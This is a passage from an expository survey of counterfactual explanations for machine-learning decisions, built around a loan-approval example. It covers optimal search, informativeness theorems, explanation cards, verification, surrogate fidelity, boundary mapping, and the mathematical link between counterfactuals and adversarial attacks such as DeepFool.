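The best distance measure depends on the question. Straight-line distance gives the right probability of a flip when the errors in the records are equally large for every feature, as in the earlier calculations. For recourse, the measure should reflect how hard each change is for the applicant, which can't be determined from the model.

### Searching without a proof

All of this requires a proof that the counterfactual is the closest, and most software doesn't provide one. Günther and colleagues write that every practical implementation relies on heuristics, search rules that tend to find a good answer but can't guarantee the best one. This claim is too strong for models built from decision trees.

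A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, only compares each feature with a fixed list of thresholds. If no savings threshold lies between £6,100 and £6,900, the model treats those two amounts identically. The infinitely many inputs therefore reduce to a finite number of combinations of intervals. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) use a solver to search for the closest combination that produces the target outcome. Given enough time, the solver proves that nothing closer exists. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) obtains the same guarantee by dividing the region with the target outcome into boxes and finding the nearest one.

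The proof can make a large difference to the advice. According to Khouna and colleagues, heuristics for tree ensembles regularly overshoot, in some earlier studies by a factor of more than ten. With a tenfold error, the refused applicant might be told she needs another £60,000 in savings when £6,000 would do. They also point out that the errors can be uneven, so one applicant may be told to change little more than necessary and another far more.

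The closest counterfactual is harder to find for neural networks. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews results on finding the smallest set of features whose change can flip a decision. This is the same as finding the closest counterfactual when distance is the number of features changed. A fast algorithm exists for a single decision tree, but for neural networks and tree ensembles the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Approximation is also hard. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) proves that for any fast algorithm, there are cases in which its counterfactual is roughly ln n times as far away as the closest one, where n grows with the size of the problem.

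These results concern the worst case, and the solvers for tree ensembles show that typical cases can be manageable. But exact methods may not finish in a practical time for deep networks, so *DASH* (2026) offers a faster heuristic. Across 9,000 tests on tabular data, it came within 5% of the best known distance about 2.3 times as often as the strongest competing method. The best known distance was only the shortest that any of the heuristics had found, and all of them may have missed a closer crossing.

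### What it takes to rule something out

Without a proof of closeness, the applicant has only a weak counterfactual. To find out how much she can conclude from it, Günther and colleagues define what makes an explanation informative. (The definition below comes from the November 2026 version of their paper. An earlier version measured how well the remaining models could fit random labels.)

Let F be the set of all models that the applicant considers possible, given what she knows. F might contain every decision tree with at most three levels, or every continuous function. Once she learns her own score, she can discard the models that would have given her a different one. The rest form the set F_predict. Once she receives the explanation, she can also discard the models for which it would be false, which leaves F_explain. Now draw a random sample S of n people from the population. The explanation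 is informative if

P(F_explain on S is strictly smaller than F_predict on S) > 0,

where "F_explain on S" means all the ways in which the models in F_explain could score the people in the sample. In other words, there must be some chance of drawing a group of people for whom the explanation rules out a set of scores that was possible before.

Almost every explanation rules out some model, so the simpler test of whether it rules out any is too weak. For example, "With savings of £10,000 you would have been approved" rules out every model that refuses a person with an income of exactly £30,000 and savings of exactly £10,000. If income and savings vary continuously, the chance that a randomly drawn person has exactly these values is zero. The applicant has therefore ruled out some models without learning anything about how the bank would treat anyone in the sample.

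With this definition, Günther and colleagues prove a theorem about counterfactuals in three parts.

| Explanation | What the applicant knows about the model | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak counterfactual | It is a tree of any depth, a continuous function or a differentiable function | Never |
| Weak counterfactual | It is a tree with at most K levels | Yes |
| Weak counterfactual and its score | Its score changes by at most L per unit of distance | Yes |
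| Closest counterfactual | It is a tree of any depth, a continuous function or a differentiable function | Yes |

The proof of the negative result relies on how flexible these models are. For any scores that were possible for the people in the sample before the explanation, some continuous function produces exactly those scores, refuses the applicant, and approves the counterfactual in a spike narrow enough to miss everyone in the sample. A tree of unlimited depth can do the same with a tiny leaf. The explanation is true of such a model, so it rules out none of the possible scores for the sample. Günther and colleagues extend the result to any finite number of weak counterfactuals.

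The result also applies when the software looks for the smallest change to any single feature, a common compromise. Suppose the bank proves that no single change smaller than £6,000 would have worked. That proof covers only applicants who differ from her in income alone or in savings alone. On a chart of income against savings, they lie on two lines through her point, and a randomly drawn person has no chance of falling exactly on either.

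The positive result for shallow trees is easiest to see with a tree that has only one question. If the bank refuses the applicant at savings of £4,000 and would approve her at £10,000 with the same income, the question must be about savings, with a threshold between those amounts. She now knows that the bank approves everyone with more than £10,000 and refuses everyone with less than £4,000, whatever their income. With two levels of questions she knows much less, because the band model is such a tree. Its first question is whether savings are above £10,000, and its second is whether they are above £12,000.

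With more levels, an explanation can count as "informative" and still be of little use. A tree with K levels has at most 2^K leaves. The proof uses a row of people in which neighbours always receive opposite decisions, so each person needs a separate leaf. With the counterfactual added, the tree needs one more leaf than it has. For a tree with ten levels, the explanation therefore rules out a pattern in which decisions alternate along a row of at least 1,023 people. Ruling out that pattern would hardly help an applicant, though the explanation may rule out other things too.

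A limit on how fast the score can change (a Lipschitz bound) is more useful. If the score changes by at most L points per unit of distance, and the counterfactual clears the threshold by m points, every input within a distance of m/L of the counterfactual has the same outcome. The band model's score changes by at most one point per £1,000. A counterfactual with savings of £11,000 scores 51, one point above the threshold, so the bank would approve everyone within £1,000 of it, which is exactly how far the band extends on either side. The applicant needs to know the counterfactual's score, because otherwise m could be arbitrarily close to zero. At savings of £10,000, on the boundary, m is zero and the bound doesn't guarantee the outcome for any neighbouring input. A counterfactual slightly past the boundary is therefore better than the closest one for learning how the model behaves on the other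 side.

The closest counterfactual is informative because everyone closer to the input than the counterfactual is must get the same decision as the input. There is some chance that everyone in the sample falls inside this ball, in which case the explanation rules out every set of scores that gives any of them the other decision. However, this knowledge covers only the applicant's own side of the boundary. She will still be refused after any change smaller than the distance to the counterfactual, but there is no guarantee that anyone near the counterfactual will be approved. Under an unrestricted model, the approved region there might be tiny. Knowing the boundary's tangent at the counterfactual does not help, since a differentiable boundary can turn arbitrarily sharply just beyond that point.

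The theorem assumes that the features vary continuously. If every feature is a yes-or-no answer, a random person may well match the counterfactual exactly, and even a weak counterfactual is informative about people with that profile. It still guarantees nothing about other profiles.

### Are real models this strange?

No bank would deliberately build a model that approves applicants at a single point and rejects those at every point nearby. Training algorithms also tend to favour some functions over others, so the negative result may apply only to models that nobody uses.

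Günther and colleagues reply that F describes what the recipient knows, not what the model is like. The bank's model may be well behaved, but an applicant who can't inspect it isn't entitled to rely on that. They make the same point in their paper on explanation cards. The random forest in that paper, whose decisions flip and then flip back, is a standard one with 20 trees, trained on American census data. Their negative results also hold for whole families of functions in common use, such as decision trees, and not just for a few odd functions, as long as nothing limits the complexity.

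This answers the objection as far as guarantees are concerned, but a counterfactual may still be evidence. Suppose the applicant has reason to think that nine in ten banks use models in which more savings never hurt, and that the tenth uses something like the band model. If both kinds of model are equally likely to produce the counterfactual she received, she can be 90% confident that £13,000 would also be enough. She had no idea what amount she needed before the explanation, so she has learned something from it with the help of her background knowledge. The explanation is still uninformative by the definition above, which counts only what she can exclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues suggest a version of the definition based on high probability as future work, in connection with many explanations, and accept that uninformative explanations can be useful hints for exploring data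 or debugging a model.

How much the one misleading counterfactual in ten matters depends on the stakes. A programmer who follows a misleading hint loses an afternoon, but a loan applicant who saves for two years may still be refused the loan. She usually knows the least about the model. The bank knows much more and could check the region around the counterfactual for her.

### Explanation cards

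Günther and colleagues propose that providers run this check and report the result on an explanation card, a short text stating which conclusions the recipient may draw. They turn the three beliefs people tend to hold about nearby points into formal conditions. Below, x₀ is the applicant, x_C the counterfactual, f the model's score and t the approval threshold.

Monotonicity in a feature holds for a set of approved points containing x_C if raising that feature by any amount from any point in the set keeps the score at or above t.

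The counterfactual is stable if it lies strictly inside a stability region, a box with limits l and u such that f(x) ≥ t for every x between them. The limits may be infinite.

The counterfactual is stable around the input if there are limits l and u around x₀ such that, for every x between them,

f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀)).

The bank refuses everyone in this box as they are and would approve all of them after the same change.

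To see how much a card can add, suppose both loan models produce the same counterfactual for the refused applicant, with savings of £11,000 and income unchanged.

| | Additive model | Band model |
|---|---|---|
| The advice stays valid for | Incomes above £29,000 with savings above £10,500 | Savings of £10,000 to £12,000, any income |
| Is it safe to save more? | Yes, without limit | Only up to £12,000 |
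| The same advice works for applicants with | Incomes of £29,000 to £34,000 and savings of £3,500 to £8,000 | Savings of £3,000 to £5,000, any income |

The bare counterfactual is the same for both banks, but the cards would lead an applicant to behave quite differently. The boxes shown for the additive model are only some of the possible ones. Its boundary is slanted, so any box with sides parallel to the axes leaves out some people whom the bank would approve. The example uses £11,000 instead of the minimum of £10,000 because the closest counterfactual lies on the boundary, and no box that contains only approvals can have that point strictly inside it. A provider therefore has to choose between the smallest change and one with some room around it.

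Günther and colleagues prove that, for continuous models, a counterfactual with either kind of stability is informative. A counterfactual with neither a proof of closeness nor one of these boxes is uninformative. Monotonicity alone isn't enough, because it may hold only along a single line from the counterfactual, and a random person has zero probability of falling on that line. Monotonicity adds much more information when combined with a box, since it can remove the upper limit on a feature.

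Their example card uses a decision tree trained on the South German Credit dataset, whose amounts are in Deutschmarks (DM). The card tells an applicant that the system refused her because she has no savings, and advises her to open a savings account and put 100 DM in it. The advice remains valid as long as her savings stay above 100 DM and she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and other credits don't affect it, but a change in her job or number of dependants might. The card also says that applicants younger than 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings are refused for the same reason and get the same advice.

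An applicant could never have guessed the condition about the checking account. Someone who opens a savings account might easily open a checking account on the same visit, which would take her outside the region where approval is certain. On a second card, for a model that predicts income, the recommendation is a master's degree and a 32-hour working week. The result is guaranteed only if the person's education stops at a master's degree, so a doctorate might undo it.

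For a single decision tree, these regions take very little computation. Every question on the way to the counterfactual's leaf sets a limit on one feature, such as "savings above 100 DM", and together the limits form a box in which the decision can't change. Shifting this box back by the recommended change and keeping the part that overlaps with the applicant's own leaf gives the region of applicants who can use the same advice. The box may be smaller than it could be, because a neighbouring leaf may also lead to approval. This is why the wording on the card is that other changes "may" alter the decision.

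DiCE generated the counterfactuals with a genetic algorithm, a heuristic that repeatedly varies and selects candidates, so a smaller change might also have worked. The cards deal with the assumption that nearby points behave alike and do not cover whether the change is the smallest one.

The same method works less well with a random forest. The counterfactual falls into one leaf of every tree, and the method can confirm that the decision is constant only where all those leaves overlap. With a hundred trees, that overlap may be tiny. The true region could be much larger, but finding it requires a search over many combinations of leaves. A card with a tiny region is still correct, but it is not much use to the applicant. Günther and colleagues count it as a merit that the card would expose such a model. They leave it to future studies to test whether people misread explanations less often when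 they have a card.

### Regions that a solver proves

Establishing a region for a neural network requires a proof about infinitely many inputs. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) does this with a solver that either proves a claim about the network or returns an input that violates it. The system explains a decision about an image, given a limit ε on how far each pixel may change. For each pixel in turn, the solver checks whether the decision can change when that pixel and those already set aside as irrelevant vary by up to ε, while the rest keep their values. If the decision can't change, VeriX sets the pixel aside too. Otherwise the pixel becomes part of the explanation, and the input that the solver returned is a counterfactual.

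VeriX produces a proven region around the original image, in which all the irrelevant pixels can vary at once without changing the prediction, and one counterfactual for each pixel in the explanation. These counterfactuals show where the region could not be extended. No pixel in them differs from the original by more than ε, but they need not be the closest counterfactuals, and VeriX does not prove a region around them. It therefore describes the input's side of the boundary, whereas an explanation card is mainly used to describe the other side.

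Such proofs are slow because each pixel requires a separate check, and each check is an NP-complete problem for the most common types of network. On small networks, an explanation took an average of 175 seconds for a handwritten digit and 854 seconds for a traffic sign. Anchors, a heuristic method that looks for parts of an image that are almost always enough to determine the decision, took 13 and 26 seconds, but its explanations were much less reliable. Wu and colleagues tested 100 of them for each type of image by overlaying the rest of the picture with 1,000 other images. The decision stayed the same every time for only 37 of the digits and 15 of the signs.

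VeriX scores 100% by construction in this comparison, but its guarantee covers much milder changes than the overlays, which replaced whole backgrounds. Pixels could vary by at most 5% for the digits and 0.5% for the signs. The explanation also depends on ε, the maximum change allowed per pixel. For one image of a zero, no change of up to 1% per pixel could flip the decision, so every pixel was irrelevant at that setting. As ε increased, the explanation included more pixels.

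Researchers have since found several ways to save time. One is to use an incomplete solving method, which sometimes fails to reach a verdict. When that happens, VeriX keeps the pixel in the explanation, so the guarantee still holds but the explanation grows. For the digits, this cut the average time from 175 to 106 seconds and raised the number of pixels from 181 to 331. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, first shrink the network so that any set of features that suffices for the small network also suffices for the original. *FAME* (2026) removes the need to go through the features in order. Exact verification is still limited to small and medium-sized networks, according to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026).

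Ignatiev and colleagues use solvers to find regions that provably lie on the far side of the boundary, for both tree ensembles and neural networks. They start with a minimal set of features whose change can flip the decision, and an altered input that does so. They then look for a small set of the altered input's feature values that guarantees the new outcome. The values in this set that differ from the original are the recommended change, those that match it must stay the same, and all other features can vary freely. In the loan decision with a guarantor, this method shows that a savings account works only for someone who keeps her job. The definition doesn't use distance, so there is no need to choose a distance measure, but the same input may have several such explanations.

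A guarantee of this kind fixes some features at exact values. For example, "savings of exactly £10,000, at any income" covers only a line on the chart. A random applicant has no chance of being on that line, so by Günther and colleagues' definition the guarantee would be uninformative about an unrestricted continuous model. The problem is less serious for a tree ensemble, because at any given income the model's output is the same for all savings values between two neighbouring thresholds. The guarantee therefore covers a strip that contains real applicants.

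A solver can also help when the closest counterfactual cannot be found. Suppose it proves that no change smaller than £5,000 flips the decision, and a quick search finds a flip at £6,000. The nearest part of the boundary must lie between those distances. Like a closest counterfactual, the proof shows that the decision stays the same throughout a ball around the applicant, so it is informative however complex the model is.

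## How many explanations it takes to map the boundary

Suppose the bank with the band model explains its decisions to two refused applicants. The one with savings of £4,000 learns that £10,000 would have been enough, and the one with £15,000 learns that the bank would have approved her at £12,000. Together they know both edges of the band, which neither could have worked out alone, but they can't tell whether the bank approves people in another band higher up. How many explanations they would need to find out depends on what they already know about the model and how they fill the gaps between the points they have.

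### Guessing from a handful of counterfactuals

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, ran an early test of how much of the boundary a set of counterfactuals conveys. Their method, DiCE, searches for several counterfactuals at once by minimising

average miss of the target outcome + λ₁ × average distance from the input − λ₂ × diversity.

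Diversity is the determinant of a matrix of pairwise similarities, where the similarity of two counterfactuals at distance D is 1/(1 + D). For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

The researchers used a nearest-neighbour classifier to stand in for a person who sees the counterfactuals and guesses how the model would treat other inputs. For any new input, the classifier finds the closest point among the original input and its counterfactuals, and predicts that point's outcome. The researchers compared these predictions with the model's decisions on 1,000 random points around each original input, within a radius of 0.5, 1 or 2 median absolute deviations. This deviation measures how widely a feature varies, with half of all people falling within one deviation of the median. If the deviation for income were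 £8,000, the smallest radius would cover incomes up to £4,000 above or below the applicant's. For comparison, they also tested LIME, which fitted its linear surrogate to 5,000 samples, while the nearest-neighbour classifier had at most ten counterfactuals.

Most points near an input share its outcome, so a classifier that never predicted a flip could look accurate. Mothilal and colleagues therefore measured precision (the share of predicted flips that are real), recall (the share of real flips that the classifier finds) and F1, which combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). On Adult-Income, a census dataset used to predict who earns more than $50,000, four counterfactuals gave an F1 of 0.44 at the smallest radius, against 0.19 for LIME. The counterfactuals also did better in most other settings. On LendingClub, a set of loan records, however, ten counterfactuals had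 a lower F1 than LIME at the smallest radius. Their precision was much higher, at 0.61 against 0.19, but they found fewer of the real flips than LIME, which predicted a flip for most points.

An F1 of 0.44 is still low. If precision and recall were equal, the classifier would miss 56% of the real flips, and 56% of its predicted flips would be false. Predicting a flip for every point would give the same score if 28% of the points flipped.

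The nearest-neighbour rule causes part of the problem because it draws its dividing line halfway between the input and the counterfactual. If the refused applicant has £4,000 in savings and the counterfactual has £10,000, the line falls at £7,000, so the rule predicts approval for someone with £8,000, whom the bank would refuse. DiCE reduces this error by placing its counterfactuals slightly past the boundary, where the model gives the new outcome a probability of about 73%.

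The radius also limited only the numerical features. Categorical features such as occupation and marital status, which make up six of the eight features in Adult-Income, took random values. Many test points therefore represented people quite unlike the original person, so the scores reflect the area immediately around an input less well than the small radius would lead a reader to expect.

F1 scores rose quickly with the first few counterfactuals, and Mothilal and colleagues suggest that two may be enough to give a reasonable idea of the local decision boundary. Diversity made little difference to the scores except on LendingClub. Simpler search methods scored about as well but often failed to find ten distinct counterfactuals.

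### Why linear surrogates miss the boundary

LIME had far more samples than the nearest-neighbour classifier, but few of them may have been close to the boundary. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how this affects similar surrogates. The experiment used a small neural network trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. For each of 50 inputs almost exactly on the network's boundary, with predicted probabilities between 49% and 51%, Burger fitted a surrogate to 3,000 random points around the input and tested it on 4,500 others.

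The mean squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 within 0.3 units of the input. Taking square roots, that is a typical error of 23 percentage points overall and 33 close to the input. Burger also compared the surrogates with a constant guess:

skill = 1 − (error of the surrogate) / (error of the constant guess).

Average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood and only 0.258 close to the input, where the explanation is supposed to apply.

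This doesn't show in the overall score because so few test points are close to the input. Burger drew them from a two-dimensional bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Only 4.4% of them therefore fall within 0.3 units of the centre, and 78% are more than 0.7 units away. With more features, the share near the centre would be even smaller. The crescents are only about three units long, so the surrogates were fitted to much of the dataset.

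LIME's default settings cause a similar problem. Its default neighbourhood width is ¾√n for n features, which Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, consider too wide to be local. For a wine dataset with 13 features, that width is 2.7. In their test on a neural network trained on this dataset, LIME's typical error was 0.064 at a width of 0.1 and 0.499 at the default width. For comparison, always answering 50% would never be wrong by more than 0.5. Their own method, which samples directly from the chosen neighbourhood and fits a surrogate made of several linear pieces, reduced the error at the default width to 0.202.

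*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) describes another way a good average can mislead. A linear explanation lists a few features, and readers tend to apply it to cases that share them. LIME's explanations can be accurate on average over the neighbourhood but unreliable for those cases. Letting LIME list more features doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse.

Narrowing the neighbourhood helps only if the boundary passes through it. If an applicant is far from the boundary, the bank may refuse every sample near her, and the surrogate then has no information about where approvals begin.

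### Bracketing the boundary

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sampling at the boundary. It starts with 150 slightly altered copies of the input. For each copy, it searches for a small change that flips the decision, and then for a small change to the resulting point that flips the decision back. This gives a pair of points close together on opposite sides of the boundary. A linear classifier fitted to all the pairs approximates the nearest stretch of the boundary.

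Under the additive model, one pair might have an income of £30,000 and savings just below and just above £10,000, while another might have an income of £31,000 and savings just below and just above £9,500. The fitted line would slope, showing that extra income makes up for lower savings. Under the band model, the savings in every pair would fall on either side of £10,000 whatever the income, so the line would be level. The pairs distinguish two models that can produce the same counterfactual, although they would not reveal the band's upper limit.

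Khadka and colleagues tested four versions of ABLE on three kinds of neural network and six datasets. They measured fidelity by R². Like Burger's skill score, it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate no better than a constant guess. The four versions averaged between 0.83 and 0.91, while LIME averaged 0.50. The best version of ABLE beat all four rival methods in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset.

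The gain in stability was much smaller. The researchers added slight noise to each input and compared the five most important features before and after. The score is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so if one of the five changes, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. ABLE averaged 0.90 to 0.93, LIME 0.88, and GLIME, a variant of LIME with steadier sampling, 0.90.

The fidelity comparison is not quite even, because Khadka and colleagues scored each method on samples from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's neighbourhood had a radius of only 0.2, and a linear model is easier to fit in a small region. Widening the radius to 1 lowered ABLE's average only from 0.91 to 0.89, so the radius may not explain much of the gap. A more serious limitation is that the test points surrounded the input, not the boundary, so a high R² does not directly show that the fitted line follows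 the boundary.

Fidelity rose from 0.84 with 50 pairs to 0.91 with 150, but each addition helped less than the one before. All the pairs start from copies of the same input, so adding more only maps one stretch of the boundary more precisely. Mapping the rest requires explanations of other people's decisions.

### How fast the error falls

Dissanayake and Dutta calculated how quickly a map of the whole boundary improves as closest counterfactuals accumulate. They proved that each one gives a tangent to the boundary. If the approved region is also convex, meaning that a straight line between two approved inputs never leaves it, then the whole region lies on one side of every tangent. Enough tangents enclose it in a flat-sided shape. The map is wrong only in the gaps between this shape and the true region, where it predicts approval but the bank refuses.

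For example, if the approved region is a circle, four evenly spaced tangents form a square around it with 27% more area than the circle. Eight tangents form an octagon that is 5.5% too large, and with sixteen the excess is 1.3%. Doubling the number of tangents cuts the error to about a quarter.

For d features and n explanations of randomly chosen refusals, Dissanayake and Dutta prove that the expected error shrinks in proportion to

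n^(−2/(d−1))

as n becomes large. The error here is the share of all possible inputs, counted equally, on which the map and the model disagree. To make it ten times smaller, one needs 10^((d−1)/2) times as many explanations.

| Number of features | Error shrinks as | Explanations needed for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/n² | About 3 times as many |
| 3 | 1/n | 10 times as many |
| 5 | 1/√n | 100 times as many |
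| 11 | 1/n^(1/5) | 100,000 times as many |
| 21 | 1/n^(1/10) | 10 billion times as many |

These figures apply to smoothly curved boundaries. In simulations with spherical boundaries, the error fell faster than the formula predicts, so the table is a better guide to how the difficulty grows than to how many explanations a particular model needs.

Flat boundaries are much easier to map. One closest counterfactual determines the additive model's whole boundary if the recipient knows it is a straight line. For the band model, the two applicants' explanations are enough if the applicants know that the approved region is convex and that the bank measured straight-line distance. Convexity also rules out a second approved band at higher savings. If the bank approved people on the same income with savings of £11,000 and £20,000, it would have to approve everyone on that income with savings in between,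 but it refused the applicant who had £15,000.

Few real models guarantee convexity. Mapping is harder when the refused region bulges outwards, because two similar applicants inside it can have closest counterfactuals that are far apart. The tangents then leave gaps unless the explained cases are much closer together.

For ReLU networks, whose boundaries consist of flat pieces, Dissanayake and Dutta replace convexity with a different argument. They divide the space of inputs into cells small enough for the boundary to be flat inside nearly every cell it crosses. One closest counterfactual per cell then determines the boundary. If the boundary crosses k cells, and a random input has at least a probability v of having its closest counterfactual in any given one of them, the chance that n random inputs cover every cell is at least

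1 − k(1 − v)^n.

With 50 cells and v = 1%, about 690 explanations give a 95% chance of covering every cell. With v = 0.1%, it takes about 6,900. The number required therefore depends mostly on the part of the boundary that is hardest to find. That part might be the edge of a narrow strip of refusals between two approved regions, where hardly any applicants fall.

### When the bank explains only refusals

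Approved applicants rarely ask for an explanation, so a bank may provide counterfactuals only for refusals. People who pool these explanations to estimate their chances before applying may then place the boundary too close to the refused applicants.

The error arises if they train their own model and treat the counterfactuals as ordinary approved cases. Training usually leaves some distance between a model's boundary and the examples on either side. The counterfactuals lie almost on the bank's boundary, but the refused applicants are further away, so the new boundary falls between the two groups and the model predicts approval for people the bank would refuse. The nearest-neighbour rule produced the same error by placing the boundary at £7,000. If the bank explained approvals as well, there would also be counterfactuals just inside the refused region, which would keep the new boundary from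 shifting.

Training the new model to treat counterfactuals as points near the boundary can avoid much of this shift. Dissanayake and Dutta compared the two approaches on four datasets, using 400 queries to the original model and explanations only for unfavourable decisions. The table shows fidelity, the share of real test cases on which the new model and the original made the same decision.

| Dataset | Counterfactuals treated as ordinary cases | Counterfactuals treated as near the boundary |
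|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 91% | 94% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 92% | 96% |
| DCCC (credit-card default) | 89% | 99% |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 91% | 96% |

The results were nearly as good when the new model had one more layer than the original. In a separate test of the second approach on HELOC with 200 queries, five of the six kinds of counterfactual gave a fidelity of 95% or 96%. The sixth, from a method that uses a neural network to generate realistic inputs, gave 82%.

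Fidelity can exceed 90% after 400 queries, even with more than a few features, because the convergence formula describes how slowly the remaining error shrinks, not how large it is at first. The new models were also neural networks like the originals, which ruled out many strange boundaries from the start. Dissanayake and Dutta also varied how gradually a model's scores changed, and found that models with more gradual changes were easier to reproduce.

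A model can also have high fidelity and still map the boundary poorly, because decisions on people far from the boundary are easy to predict. Suppose a new model's decisions differ from the bank's for 6% of applicants, all of them among the 12% closest to the boundary. Its overall fidelity is 94%, but it matches the bank's decisions for only half of those borderline applicants, which is no better than chance.

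### When no finite number is enough

Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of weak counterfactuals is uninformative if the model could be any continuous function, any differentiable function or a decision tree of any depth. The argument for a single weak counterfactual also applies to many, because a continuous function can approve a thousand points in narrow spikes and still give the people in a random sample any scores that were possible before the explanations.

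This may look like a contradiction of the convergence result, but the two theorems make different assumptions and answer different questions.

| | Dissanayake and Dutta | Günther and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Closest counterfactuals | Weak counterfactuals |
| Boundary | Smooth, with a convex approved region | No limit on complexity |
| Number of explanations | Growing without limit | Any finite number |
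| Question | How large is the average error? | What can the recipient rule out with certainty? |

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each contributes. Suppose the counterfactuals are weak but the applicant knows the approved region is convex. She receives three counterfactuals: an income of £30,000 with savings of £10,000, £42,000 with £4,000, and £40,000 with £12,000. The bank must then approve everyone inside the triangle these points form. A random person has some chance of being inside it, so the explanations are informative.

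Now suppose the counterfactuals are the closest ones but the model is unrestricted. Even one counterfactual then gives information about the refused side. But if the bank explains only refusals, no finite number of these explanations guarantees an approval anywhere except at the counterfactuals themselves, because the spikes are still possible on the approved side.

The number of explanations needed also depends on how much certainty is required. Someone who has drawn a map by any method can test it on new, randomly chosen applicants. If the map agrees with the bank on all 300 of 300 applicants, they can be 95% confident that it is wrong for less than 1% of the population, however complicated the bank's model is. The fidelity figures in the previous table are evidence of this kind. The test doesn't rule out spikes, but it shows that they affect few people. It requires access to the bank's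 decisions as well as its explanations, and the result holds only for the population the test cases came from.

### Where the boundary is complicated

A winding stretch of boundary takes more explanations to map than a straight one. In *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2024) developed GPEC, which estimates where this is a problem. It applies to explanations that give each feature a weight, such as LIME's, and not to counterfactuals. In their example, two patients have similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same diagnosis. The boundary near them winds so much that the most important feature is different for each, so one patient's explanation is a poor guide to the other's.

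GPEC first samples points on the boundary and estimates the distance between them along the boundary, which is longer than the straight-line distance if the boundary bends. It converts this distance D into a similarity, e^(−λD), where λ sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. With λ = 1, two boundary points one unit apart have a similarity of 0.37 if the boundary between them is straight. If the boundary bends enough to make the distance along it two units, the similarity is 0.14.

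For any two inputs, GPEC averages these similarities, giving more weight to boundary points near the inputs. It then uses a Gaussian process, which predicts a value from the values at similar points and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. An explanation's uncertainty is high if few explained cases are nearby or if the boundary between them is complicated. Hill and colleagues prove that bending part of a boundary made of flat pieces always lowers the similarity between inputs.

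One test of GPEC used an artificial boundary that oscillates faster as one feature approaches zero. Average uncertainty was highest for values of that feature between −4 and 4, where the boundary is most complicated. Another test used models trained with increasingly strong penalties on complexity. As the penalty rose, average uncertainty fell from 2.67 to 0.25 on the German Credit dataset and from 0.24 to 0.08 on MNIST, but barely changed on CIFAR-10, from 0.029 to 0.028. These tests show that GPEC's estimates usually follow the complexity of the model, but they don't show that explanations with high uncertainty are wrong more often.

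Such estimates could help a bank or an auditor decide where to collect more explanations. Hill and colleagues suggest taking more samples near an input when uncertainty is high, or warning the user. But GPEC can only measure the parts of the boundary that its sampling finds. If all its boundary points for the band model lay on the line at £10,000, it would treat the boundary as a single straight line and miss the upper limit at £12,000.

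## Boundary crossings that no real case would reach

Training determines a model's boundary only in regions that contain training examples. A learning algorithm adjusts the boundary until the model classifies most of those examples correctly, and shifting it through an empty region doesn't change how many it gets right. The boundary's position there depends on the model's general shape. A search for the smallest change stops at the nearest crossing whether or not there are training examples nearby, even if the input there is a student with a grade average of −1.6.

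### Why the search leaves the data

Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, explains why this happens so often with images. A small greyscale image of a digit has 784 pixels, and the training images are a tiny fraction of all the possible ones. The classifier has to give every possible image one of ten labels, including images that show nothing. Real threes and real fives differ greatly pixel by pixel, so the image nearest to a real three that the classifier labels "five" is hardly ever a real five. It is usually a slightly altered three, of a kind that did not occur in training, which a person would still call a three.

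Loan applications have fewer features, and the links between them are simpler. Search tools for such data also tend to change only one or two features, which preserves many of these links. Freiesleben therefore expects counterfactuals for tabular data to stay closer to real cases. But changing one feature at a time can also break a link. For example, a tool might raise an applicant's work experience to 20 years and leave her age at 25, a combination no real applicant would have.

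Researchers disagree about why a tiny change to an image can change the label a classifier gives it. One early explanation was that the altered images fall in rare pockets of inputs that neither the training data nor the test data cover. In that case, a counterfactual of this kind reveals little about how the model treats ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. If they are right, the counterfactual may show a pattern that the model regularly uses.

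### The same mathematics as an attack

An attacker trying to fool a model also looks for a small change that flips its decision. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) worked out when an attack and a counterfactual search give the same answer. They compared Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual method with two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, on models whose score is linear, f(x) = w · x + b, at least near the input.

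Let m be the number of points by which the input misses the boundary. All three methods move the input in the direction of the weights w and differ only in how far they move it.

| Method | Change to the input |
|---|---|
| Wachter's method | m / (λ + ‖w‖²) × w |
| DeepFool | m / ‖w‖² × w |
| Carlini–Wagner | c × w |

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and c is a setting of the attack. λ is the weight on distance, so lowering it has the same effect as raising the λ in Wachter's original formula.

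The refused applicant is 12 points short under the additive model, whose weights are 1 and 2, so ‖w‖² is 5. DeepFool multiplies the weights by 12/5, or 2.4, which raises her income by £2,400 and her savings by £4,800. This is exactly her closest counterfactual under straight-line distance. The Carlini–Wagner attack produces the same point if c is 2.4, and Wachter's method approaches it as λ falls towards zero. (Pawelczyk and colleagues give a positive value of λ at which the match should be exact. For these weights it is 1.25, which leaves her score at 47.6, so the match seems to hold only in the limit.)

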